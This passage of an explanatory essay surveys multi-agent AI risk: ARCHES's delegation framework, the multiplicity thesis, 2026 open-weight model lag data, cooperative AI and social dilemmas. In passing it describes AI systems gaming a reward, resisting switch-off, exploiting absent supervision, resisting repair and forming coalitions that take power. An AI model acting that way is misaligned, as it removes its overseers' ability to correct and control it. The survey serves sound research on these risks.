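# Multi-agent and multipolar accounts of AI risk, and what single-agent alignment leaves out

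## What it means to align one AI system with one principal

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people want. Most of this work considers one system serving one person or organisation. In about 2019, a smaller group of researchers began to ask what happens when many such systems, serving different people, interact in markets, on roads or in negotiations. They suspected that things could go badly even if every system served its own side faithfully.

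The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, as an estate agent acts for a homeowner selling a house. This arrangement can go wrong because the estate agent knows more about the market than the homeowner does, and may care more about a quick sale than a high price. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied these terms to AI. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on superintelligent machines, lists two principal-agent problems. A sponsor has to get an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes, and a developer has to get an AI system to carry out the developer's. From here on, "agent" means an AI system that acts for a principal, and "single-agent alignment" means the problem of making one such system act as its one principal wants.

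### Narrow and broad senses of "aligned"

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." His model is a human assistant doing their honest best. An assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them is still aligned, even if H prefers oranges. Such an assistant can also misread an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Because the definition concerns motives, more knowledge makes an assistant better but not more aligned. Christiano gave the same account on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, under the name "intent alignment".

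In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask for agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The apple-buyer fails this standard but passes Christiano's. The difference hardly matters for one assistant on one shopping trip, but it matters more when several loyal agents fail because they know too little about each other, since Christiano's definition still counts each of them as aligned.

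Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, since it is hard to say what a machine is "trying" to do. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) holds that an AI agent, unlike a human one, has no values of its own, only the objectives that people program into it. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not spend their lives maximising it. Christiano's caution seems more appropriate for systems that learn their behaviour.

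In the broader, more demanding sense, an aligned system is one that is good for the world. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist version of the goal of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi use "social value alignment" to mean that AI systems embody principles that the people they affect would widely endorse. A system that loyally helps a burglar plan a break-in is aligned in the narrow sense but not in the broad one.

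Some definitions cover both senses. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how AI might lead to human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) call a system aligned if it behaves well by the values of another entity, which can be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. If humanity can be the principal, nearly any AI disaster counts as misalignment, because humanity did not want it, and the question of whether alignment research leaves something out has a trivial answer. Below, "alignment" therefore has the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

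Christiano defends the narrow sense on practical grounds. He considers the broader definitions defensible, but thinks they include many subproblems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. Some term has to distinguish getting a system to try to do what its principal wants from working out what is right.

### Why research began with one principal and one agent

Aligning even one AI system with one principal remains an unsolved problem. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, by maximising its score. It kept circling, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. Leike and colleagues list more serious possibilities, including a system that has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, or one that looks for shortcuts whenever its supervisor is absent. All of these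 failures could occur with only one agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their survey, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, that the single-system problem is still far from solved, and that settings with many agents are strictly more complex.

The one-to-one case also looked simpler, and mathematically it is. Give every action *a* open to the agent a number *u(a)* for how much the principal would value it. The agent should take the action with the highest number. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, contrast this with an agent that serves *N* people at once, each with a separate value function *U*<sub>i</sub>. It now has to maximise a weighted sum,

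*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>N</sub>*U*<sub>N</sub>,

within rules about whose orders take precedence and who may see which information. Someone outside the calculation must supply the weights *w*<sub>i</sub>. If a chief executive tells the assistant to halt a project and an engineer tells it to carry on, no amount of study of either person's wishes will yield those weights.

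Leike and colleagues deliberately confine themselves to "aligning a single agent to a single user". They say that whose preferences the agent should follow, and how it should trade one user's against another's, are obviously important questions but out of scope. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), alignment research usually narrows the problem this way in the belief that loyalty to the operator's intent will avert the most severe catastrophes. If that belief is right, it is reasonable to start with the single-user case, but the multi-agent authors dispute it.

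Yang and colleagues describe how developers still build chat models around one user. The usual message format has a single slot for "the user", which several people would have to share. Training on human feedback typically reduces preferences to one numerical reward. Yet real agents seldom serve only one party. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties who may all have a claim on the same agent. Critch and Krueger, who call the one-to-one case "single/single delegation", let an institution count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it like one person. They leave the question of when that condition holds to future research. The single principal is therefore an idealisation, though a fairly harmless one when someone asks an assistant to book a train.

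The expectation that a single agent would end up in control of the world also made the one-to-one picture attractive. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine. A technological breakthrough could produce one if whoever gained a decisive lead in AI used it to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. If the singleton is an AI system, aligning it would be most of the work of making AI safe, because almost everything depends on what that system is trying to do and no rival remains whose choices could spoil the result.

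A unipolar world has one dominant actor. A multipolar world has several powerful actors, here equipped with AI, none of which dominates. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of how a rapid advance in AI might end, allows that a multipolar world could be stable and last. In such a world the argument from the singleton no longer applies, and the concern becomes failures of coordination. Bostrom writes in his note that a singleton can by definition solve global coordination problems, and he lists arms races among those that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve.

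### What changes when several agents meet

Adding a second principal with their own agent makes the problem one of game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others will do. The parties' goals may coincide, conflict or partly overlap.

In a common-interest situation, the two sides have identical goals. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two teammates who can only win a prize together. Two people who each want a prize that only one can have are rivals, even though their wishes may sound alike. A situation is constant-sum if whatever one side gains the other must lose. In noughts and crosses, for example, every move that brings one player closer to winning brings the other closer to losing.

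Most situations in life are mixed-motive, meaning that the people involved have partly overlapping goals. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would gladly make room, provided the first keeps moving across and doesn't settle in front. Both want traffic to flow, but each would like to be ahead. To show how common such situations are, the paper considers the simplest games, in which two players have two choices each and rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common.

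Dafoe and colleagues observe that if alignment succeeds, a principal and its agent have a pure common interest. But the agent also takes on its principal's conflicts with others, so even perfect alignment within each pair does not change the relation between pairs. Hammond and colleagues expect that agents well aligned to their users will both cooperate and compete, much as people do.

Two more terms describe how such meetings turn out. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. If everyone in a country drives on the left, nobody does better by switching to the right on their own, so driving on the left is an equilibrium, as is driving on the right. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, as when two children who prefer each other's sandwiches swap them.

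It would be convenient if equilibria left no Pareto improvements lying about. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard proof that they can. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the police hold two robbers and offer each the same terms:

| | Second prisoner refuses | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner refuses** | 2 years each | First 10 years, second goes free |
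| **First prisoner confesses** | First goes free, second 10 years | 5 years each |

If the second prisoner refuses to confess, the first goes free by confessing instead of serving two years. If the second confesses, the first serves five years by confessing instead of ten. Confessing is therefore better for the first prisoner either way, and the same holds for the second. Both confess and serve five years each, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Joint refusal would be a Pareto improvement, since each would serve two years. Letting the prisoners talk beforehand doesn't help, because neither can enforce the other's promise and each gains by breaking his own.

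Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for every mixed-motive outcome where a Pareto improvement was possible. This includes lawsuits, wars and the overfishing of a lake.

### A test for each failure

When something goes badly among several agents, we can ask whether the failure would show up in any fact about one principal and its own agent, such as what the principal wants, what the agent is trying to do, what the agent knows, or how it behaves when tested alone. We devised this question for this report to sort cases, and the literature has no established test of this form. The closest is the rule Hammond and colleagues used to choose their subject, which excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Their rule gives a yes or a no, but here it helps to distinguish three answers.

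A failure between agents may not be visible in any one agent's relationship with its principal. Suppose each prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma has a loyal and competent lawyer. Each lawyer advises confessing, and each is right, because the other prisoner is confessing and a client who refused would get ten years. Both clients get five years. They would have got two if both had refused, but neither lawyer, however good, could have secured that alone. An inspector could review everything that passed between one client and her lawyer and find no fault, because the problem comes from how the two pairs' choices combine. There is a formal proof that loyal AI agents can leave their principals in the same position.

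Other cases are failures only if people other than the principal count. Suppose two shops in a village each hire a manager, and the managers, without ever discussing it, stop undercutting each other. Both owners are delighted, but the customers pay more. Nothing is wrong between owner and manager unless the customers' interests count, and whether they should is an open question. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also find ways to factor in the well-being of others. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* allows that a principal may be anyone an AI system affects. On that reading, the customers are principals too, and the overcharging is an ordinary case of misalignment. How many failures fall under this answer therefore depends partly on how broadly "principal" is defined.

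In other cases, testing an agent alone could reveal the failure, but the single-agent picture gives no reason to look for it. Suppose a chauffeur who has only ever driven on the left serves an employer impeccably for years, and then they move to a country that drives on the right. A single question would have revealed the chauffeur's habit, but testing on the roads at home would never have prompted anyone to ask it. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon be dealing with one another. A defender of single-agent alignment can fairly count this kind of failure as a single-agent problem, since the defect is in one agent and its developer could correct it there, but the developer would still need to know which other agents it was going to meet.

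## The ARCHES report: delegation by many people to many AI systems

In 2020 Critch and Krueger, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the Montreal institute Mila, published the ARCHES report. They describe 29 directions for technical research and consider how each might help prevent human extinction and how it might backfire. They chose extinction rather than catastrophe in general because it is concrete and almost everybody agrees that it would be bad. They do not argue that extinction is likely, and they do not rank the directions. On the report's web page, Critch calls it "very far from an authoritative or final statement".

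The main new concept is prepotent AI. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity already has, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if all of them wanted to. This is a weaker condition than superintelligence. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by multiplying faster than its immune system can respond, and Critch and Krueger think machines that copied themselves fast enough could overwhelm humanity in a similar way. An AI system might also become prepotent by doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, or by persuading whole nations to give up control of their resources. Since people can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, oxygen and other conditions, most unstoppable changes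 to the planet would kill us unless someone took great care to keep it habitable.

Critch and Krueger count any collection of one or more automated decision-making units as an "AI system". An economy of machines could therefore be prepotent even if no single machine in it was.

### Why "delegation" replaces "alignment"

Suppose ten delivery companies each run a fleet of self-driving vans, and every fleet does exactly what its owner wants. Critch and Krueger point out that it has no clear meaning to call the ten fleets together "aligned". It could mean that each system is aligned with its own stakeholder, or that their combined behaviour is aligned with some person or group. If it is a group whose members want different things, it is unclear what being aligned with them would mean.

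ARCHES is organised around delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. This framing avoids treating an AI system as though it had a point of view, and keeps attention on the people who are answerable for it. ARCHES uses the word "misaligned" only for prepotent AI that humanity could not survive, a standard that people can agree on even if they never agree on what a good future looks like.

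The labels for the four kinds of delegation give the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second. Someone asking an AI assistant to book a train is an example of single/single delegation. A firm with a warehouse full of robots is single/multi, and a committee overseeing one system that runs a power grid is multi/single. Roads full of self-driving cars with different makers and passengers are multi/multi.

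It isn't always obvious whether to count one system or many. Critch and Krueger count several when the units run on separate hardware or virtual machines and communicate much more internally than with each other. Calling the warehouse robots a single agent would hide the work of dividing up the tasks and deciding how much each robot may do on its own initiative.

Successful delegation of any kind depends on three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to it what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by switching the system off. Critch and Krueger compare the three to a chief executive's dealings with an employee. She needs a rough idea of what he can do, has to explain what she wants,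 and should be able to cancel his building pass if he starts behaving erratically.

Each capability becomes harder to secure with more parties. A company may need to understand a competitor's system without being entitled to see the competitor's secrets. A committee must decide whether switching off its system requires everyone's consent or only one member's. A shutdown procedure that is safe for any one system may be unsafe if many systems follow it at once, just as a hospital can manage with one doctor out sick but not with all of them out. A partial shutdown can be even worse, as when pilots keep taking off after the air traffic controllers have stopped work.

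### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger argue for studying the harder cases now, even though nobody has yet solved the single/single case, because a single/single situation probably wouldn't last long. According to what they call the multiplicity thesis, soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will probably have incentives to obtain a share of control over it, and its creators or other institutions will probably have incentives to replicate what it can do.

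They give four reasons:

- Outsiders will want to own or share control of the system, because it can do so much.
- Its creators may disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the matter.
- Its creators can make money by selling copies.
- Rival research groups, once they see what the system can do, will have both intellectual and commercial reasons to build their own.

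The claim that outsiders want a share of control is the easiest of these to accept, but they may not get one. Customers get a little control, since they decide what the system works on within the developer's rules. Outsiders get much more from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3 within days of launching it, so that other organisations could host and modify it themselves. Each organisation would then have its own copy and would not need to negotiate with Moonshot for a share of control.

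Disagreement among creators is harder to measure. Teams do split, as when a group left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, one of the leading developers in 2026. But that split produced a second developer, whereas Critch and Krueger had in mind several parties sharing control of the same system.

Companies routinely sell copies of AI models. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to its October 2026 model and $10 per million tokens of output. That was the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers of closed models actually sell access and keep the weights. This makes little difference to how many agents meet in a market, but it lets one company alter or withdraw all of its agents at once, so control is less scattered than the number of customers suggests.

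There is also a commercial reason to give copies away, which Critch and Krueger did not list. Krywko reports that three days after Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let more people use the model on other companies' computers.

### How close the rivals were in late 2026

The claim that rivals replicate a powerful system can be checked against release dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open-weight release and the first time a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight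 model, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed.

Replication used to be slower. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, combined four tests into one score and found Llama 2 at 39.9 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was at 75.7. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

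The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Rankings also shift quickly. Willison reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, three points below the leading closed model. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index between versions, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable.

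Open-weight models are a demanding test of the claim because they show when an ability has become available to everyone with enough hardware. Competing closed models can be closer to one another in ability than open-weight models are to them. In October, the best models from Google and OpenAI in Willison's comparison both scored 53, the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

All this counts against the objection that one developer might get far enough ahead to establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, leaving only one powerful system. A three-month lead over a model that anyone can download does not look large enough to do that.

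It doesn't fully answer the objection, however. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull away by continually training their models on feedback from their own users. More fundamentally, a lag in days does not show how much the leader could do in that time. A three-month lead might matter little while progress is steady, but be decisive if the leading system were speeding up its own development. The multiplicity thesis is also a claim about incentives, and a rival's incentive to copy a system makes no difference if the system's owner can prevent it. The evidence therefore supports the thesis for the AI systems of 2026, none of which had shut out its rivals, but leaves open whether it holds for prepotent ones.

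Critch and Krueger do not treat a multipolar world as inevitable or desirable. They say that if research showed the relationships between very powerful systems were too complicated to make safe, researchers should press for policies under which the world builds only one such system or none.

### Three views on preparing early

Even if many parties soon have powerful AI systems, they might be able to manage the consequences when the time comes. Critch and Krueger set out three positions on whether they could.

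Optimists expect people and institutions to coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means, so they see no urgent need to solve multi/multi delegation beforehand. Such coordination has happened before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have coordinated for decades without a formal hierarchy.

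On the pessimistic view, people will struggle to coordinate unless technical solutions are ready in advance. Critch and Krueger mention the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which involved competing trading algorithms, and the First World War, in which generals sent men against machine guns using tactics from an earlier age. They also ask readers to imagine that in ten years' time half of all people could think a thousand times faster than now. Science and diplomacy might advance quickly, but pollution might also grow quickly, and some people might try to seize power while everyone else was still working out what had changed. Handing out powerful and obedient AI systems could unsettle the world in a similar way.

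ARCHES takes the precautionary view that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world needs the answers, because the best use of pessimism is to prevent what it predicts. This view makes no prediction. It is a value judgement, as ARCHES acknowledges, and a fairly undemanding one. It supports doing some of this research but doesn't settle how much of it should displace work on single-agent alignment.

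The Montreal Protocol is less reassuring than an optimist might hope. It took fourteen years, which was quick for a treaty but far longer than the few months in which a model's abilities have lately spread from one developer to anyone who wants them.

### How better alignment could do harm

Critch and Krueger think single-agent alignment is a prerequisite for everything else, and they expect research on single/single delegation to help researchers with the more complicated kinds. But they argue that the benefit of research to later research is separate from the effect of deploying its products, so progress on single-agent alignment is not necessarily good news.

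ARCHES argues from a scenario in which researchers make a breakthrough in single/single delegation while multi/multi delegation remains poorly understood. Because the new systems serve their users so well, developers release several of them to different stakeholders. The systems then interact, creating a multi/multi situation even if no one planned it. Their development didn't account for how the systems and their users would affect one another, so many errors are likely, including dangerous ones if the systems are collectively powerful enough. Society usually learns from premature deployment by correcting what went wrong, but it can't do that after an extinction.

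A comparable case might be a car manufacturer that perfects its engine and steering on an empty test track. What its engineers learn will help anyone who later designs a road system. But if the company sells a million cars before there are traffic lights, good steering will not prevent the pile-ups, and people will have bought the cars partly because they were so good.

The effect of the breakthrough depends on what developers would have done without it. If they would have held back until their systems were reliably loyal, then achieving loyalty brings the dangerous deployment forward. If they would have released the systems anyway, the breakthrough replaces many disloyal agents with loyal ones, which is surely better. Developers were selling AI systems in 2026, when aligning even one system remained an unsolved problem, which suggests that they do not wait for a complete solution. But the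 argument still holds if better alignment makes them deploy sooner, more widely or in more important jobs, which is plausible, since customers want agents that do as they ask.

### Races, displacement and dangers that nobody built

Critch and Krueger classify the ways unsurvivable AI could come about by first asking whether one team was mainly responsible for developing it. If no single team was, the risk is Type 1a, uncoordinated development. If one was, they ask whether the team failed to recognise that the technology was prepotent, whether it failed to recognise that the technology was misaligned, and whether it meant to deploy the technology. The answers give four more types of risk.

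In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system lacks some crucial ability, so it is not prepotent. Group B then publishes an algorithm, and Group A's system learns about it, acquires the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built a prepotent system, and each may have had good commercial reasons to carry on even if some of its members saw the danger. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, which every country has a local incentive to produce, and describe a gradual build-up of "AI pollution".

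A defender of single-agent alignment could answer that the example assumes what it is meant to show. If Group A's system had been thoroughly aligned with a principal who wants people to survive, a new ability would not have made it deadly. That seems right about this example, but it is less convincing about actual pollution, where many small contributions add up to harm and each party's agent may be doing just what that party asked.

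Type 2a, unsafe development races, is one of four social conditions that make the direct dangers more likely. Two teams compete to build powerful AI first, and each diverts effort from safety to speed, although both know the risks. Critch and Krueger credit the argument to earlier work, including Bostrom's and a 2016 model of such races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The failure comes from the developers' combined choices, so it can occur before any AI agents interact. Progress on alignment could make the problem worse by making competitors more willing to deploy.

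ARCHES suggests designing systems that several parties can control together, which would give each party less reason to race for sole control. The simplest version is a program that runs only after several users have each entered a password. Competition law could be an obstacle, since companies may also use shared control to gain an unfair advantage over everyone else.

Type 2b is the economic displacement of humans. Critch and Krueger imagine well-meaning people setting up autonomous, AI-run corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Similar corporations follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the first ones with raw materials. Eventually the corporations together can maintain and expand an economy with no human workers or customers. People then have nothing to trade, and so no leverage over the corporations. If the machine economy also uses up resources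 or produces waste on a scale people cannot survive, no one in particular will have decided on that result, so displacement leads back to uncoordinated development. Critch and Krueger trace the idea of an unstoppable machine economy to a 1951 paper by Alan Turing, and Critch later developed a similar story called the Production Web.

This failure is hard to describe in terms of one principal and one agent. Each corporation might faithfully serve its founder's purpose at every step, and an inspector who examined only one founder and their corporation would see a successful business.

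### How the 29 directions divide

The report's research directions fall under the four kinds of delegation and the three human capabilities like this:

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single/single** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **Single/multi** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| **Multi/single** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Multi/multi** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Critch and Krueger expect the world to end up with multi/multi delegation, but their report has only four directions for it, compared with twelve for single/single. Part of the reason is that they list a direction that bears on several kinds of delegation under the earliest of them. Direction 15, on detecting whether AI systems are becoming allies or enemies, is listed under single/multi delegation, although it also deals with wars between systems that belong to rival teams. The zero in the table is a real gap, though.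 Critch and Krueger describe the problem of shutting down many systems safely, but leave it to future researchers to find a way to start on it.

Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria, is research to identify the resources a group would need to build prepotent AI. Those resource levels could serve as thresholds for outside inspection, much as some American farming regulations apply only above a certain land area or amount of stored fuel. Researchers might begin by measuring how processing speed and memory affect performance at games. One drawback is that people tend to stay just below published limits, as drivers do with speed limits.

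Direction 27, social contract learning, is about AI systems that respect the unwritten terms on which people live together. When two self-driving cars meet, for example, there are at least four parties, the two cars and their two passengers. Each car has to accommodate the other while protecting its own passenger well enough that they will want to ride in it again. Carmakers also have to ensure that large numbers of cars don't together cause traffic jams.

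Direction 28, reimplementation security, aims to stop one party from altering its AI system in a way that endangers everyone. Critch and Krueger suggest that developers should disguise the code of any system that others could turn into a public danger before sharing it, and that someone should monitor the hardware needed to take such systems apart. Developers of open-weight models have done the opposite. Moonshot, for example, lets customers modify the models they download. A malfunctioning AI system could also use reimplementation security techniques to prevent people from repairing it.

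### Human-compatible equilibria

Direction 29 is the most ambitious of the four and deals most directly with displacement. It concerns which roles people could keep without anyone having a reason to replace them with machines. Critch and Krueger tell the story of Alice, who writes a blog to attract clients to her small business. Her competitors hire specialists in search-engine rankings, so she does too, first for the layout and then for the headlines, until the specialists write the whole blog in imitation of more successful companies. Her position as the blog's writer was unstable even though no one set out to remove her.

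ARCHES makes this precise with the idea of a program equilibrium, which comes from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs then play a game on their behalf. The pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would want to replace her own. In a Nash equilibrium, each player considers changing her choice, but here she considers replacing her whole agent, as an employer might consider replacing a worker.

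Let *H* be a human being and *Q* an AI system, and let *P* be a program that models how *H* makes decisions. Then *H*, *P* and *Q* form a human-compatible equilibrium if two conditions hold:

1. *P* and *Q* are in program equilibrium.
2. The way *P* plays against *Q* is an excellent prediction of the way *H* plays against *Q*.

Humans have an advantage in a trivial game where the other side asks "Are you human?" and pays only humans. Critch and Krueger ask whether less artificial examples exist. People are slower than software and may make worse decisions. They also cannot let others inspect their minds, which puts them at a disadvantage wherever success depends on trust.

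This last handicap matters because programs that can read each other may cooperate where people could not. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means refusing to confess, and each can read the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. Critch showed in 2019 that the programs can avoid this if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

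The two programs cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. Each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the programs find it and cooperate. Critch needed a generalised version of the theorem because a real program can only search through proofs up to some length.

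A person can't take part in this because they have no source code to show. The hope behind Direction 29 is that a good enough model of the person, *P*, could stand in for source code, so that a network of mutually trusting machines need not exclude people merely because their trustworthiness is hard to prove. The assurance is only as good as the model, and Critch and Krueger worry that any program able to reach equilibrium with *Q* might have to be very unlike a human being. Research on the subject could also produce machines that cooperate well with one another but poorly with people.

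### Failures the report names and failures it passes over

Critch and Krueger already raise several of the failures that later authors studied in detail. They mention traffic jams, local shutdowns that are dangerous in combination, and machines serving one owner that together use too much energy or produce too much waste. They consider a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. They also consider AI systems that cooperate unexpectedly well and form a coalition that can bargain with states or large corporations, or take power from people altogether.

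ARCHES hardly discusses collusion in markets. Critch and Krueger use the word "collusion" for companies that come together to govern AI jointly and then exploit the arrangement at the public's expense. They do not discuss pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, probably because their subject is human extinction, which overcharging customers would not cause.

ARCHES also says little about bargaining between agents. Its research directions on disagreement concern people who share one AI system and cannot agree on what it should do, and the remedy it proposes is a plan that all of them can accept. It barely addresses the case where each person uses a separate agent and the agents fail to reach a deal that would have suited everyone.

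## How cooperative AI became a research field

ARCHES mostly leaves aside collusion and bargaining between agents, but both became central to cooperative AI, a field that got its name in 2020. Its founders came largely from multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies groups of interacting programs. Dafoe and colleagues trace that work to the 1970s, when researchers began to simulate how such groups behave. By the 1990s they were designing programs that could trade, run auctions and negotiate. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus urged colleagues to study agents whose interests partly conflict as well as teams with a shared goal.

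### Machine learning and social dilemmas

Most of the famous successes of machine learning in multi-agent settings came in games that one side wins and the other loses, such as chess, go and two-player poker. In two-player constant-sum games like these, unlike in mixed-motive games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face.

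Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure how far this convenience had skewed research. They sorted papers by the kind of game studied, using a crude search for keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then counted citations to each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), about 10 to 15% of multi-agent citations were to papers on games of pure conflict, far more than the 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

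A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, yet each party may have a reason not to. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formal definition for two players. Let *R* be what each gets if both cooperate and *P* what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator *S*. The game is a social dilemma if *R* > *P*, *R* > *S* and 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and if at least one of two temptations is positive:

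greed = *T* − *R*, the gain from exploiting a cooperator

fear = *P* − *S*, the loss avoided by not being the only cooperator

Clifton's three examples come out like this:

| | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chicken** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Greed is the only problem, since both would rather swerve than crash. (Clifton's numbers for Chicken don't quite meet the third condition, because 2*R* and *T* + *S* are both zero.) In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Neither gains by abandoning the other, but each may go after a hare for fear that the other will.

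In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues extended these games to "sequential" social dilemmas, in which learning agents act many times and can build trust or retaliate in response to what others have done. Hammond and colleagues cite later experiments in which agents cooperated more after researchers gave them a dislike of unequal rewards. Clifton later pointed out that the games in most of this work had one obvious cooperative outcome, whereas people in real disputes often disagree about which cooperative outcome to choose.

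### Manheim's list of failures

These experiments were part of machine learning rather than AI safety. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) complained that safety researchers were paying little attention to failures between agents, even though these were already happening.

Manheim started from over-optimisation, a familiar problem with single systems. A system pursues a metric that stands in for its real goal. Improving the metric also serves the goal at first, but stops doing so when the system pushes the metric to an extreme. For example, a school that drills its pupils for an exam may raise both marks and understanding for a while, and then only marks.

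Several agents can cause this together even if none could alone. In one of Manheim's models, each agent *i* controls a quantity *x*<sub>i</sub> and tries to increase it. All of them share a goal *G*, which depends on the total:

*G* = *a* + Σ*x*<sub>i</sub> while Σ*x*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *T*

*G* = *a* − Σ*x*<sub>i</sub> once Σ*x*<sub>i</sub> > *T*

Here *T* is a threshold, not the payoff in Clifton's definition. Each agent sees only its own quantity, so each keeps increasing it and the total passes the threshold. Manheim compares this to fishing fleets in separate waters, each able to see its own catch but not the approaching collapse of the whole stock. Accidental runaways happen in even simpler systems. Two programs selling the same biology textbook on Amazon used simple pricing rules that interacted to drive the price to tens of millions of dollars.

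Manheim calls this kind of failure accidental steering and lists four others:

- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
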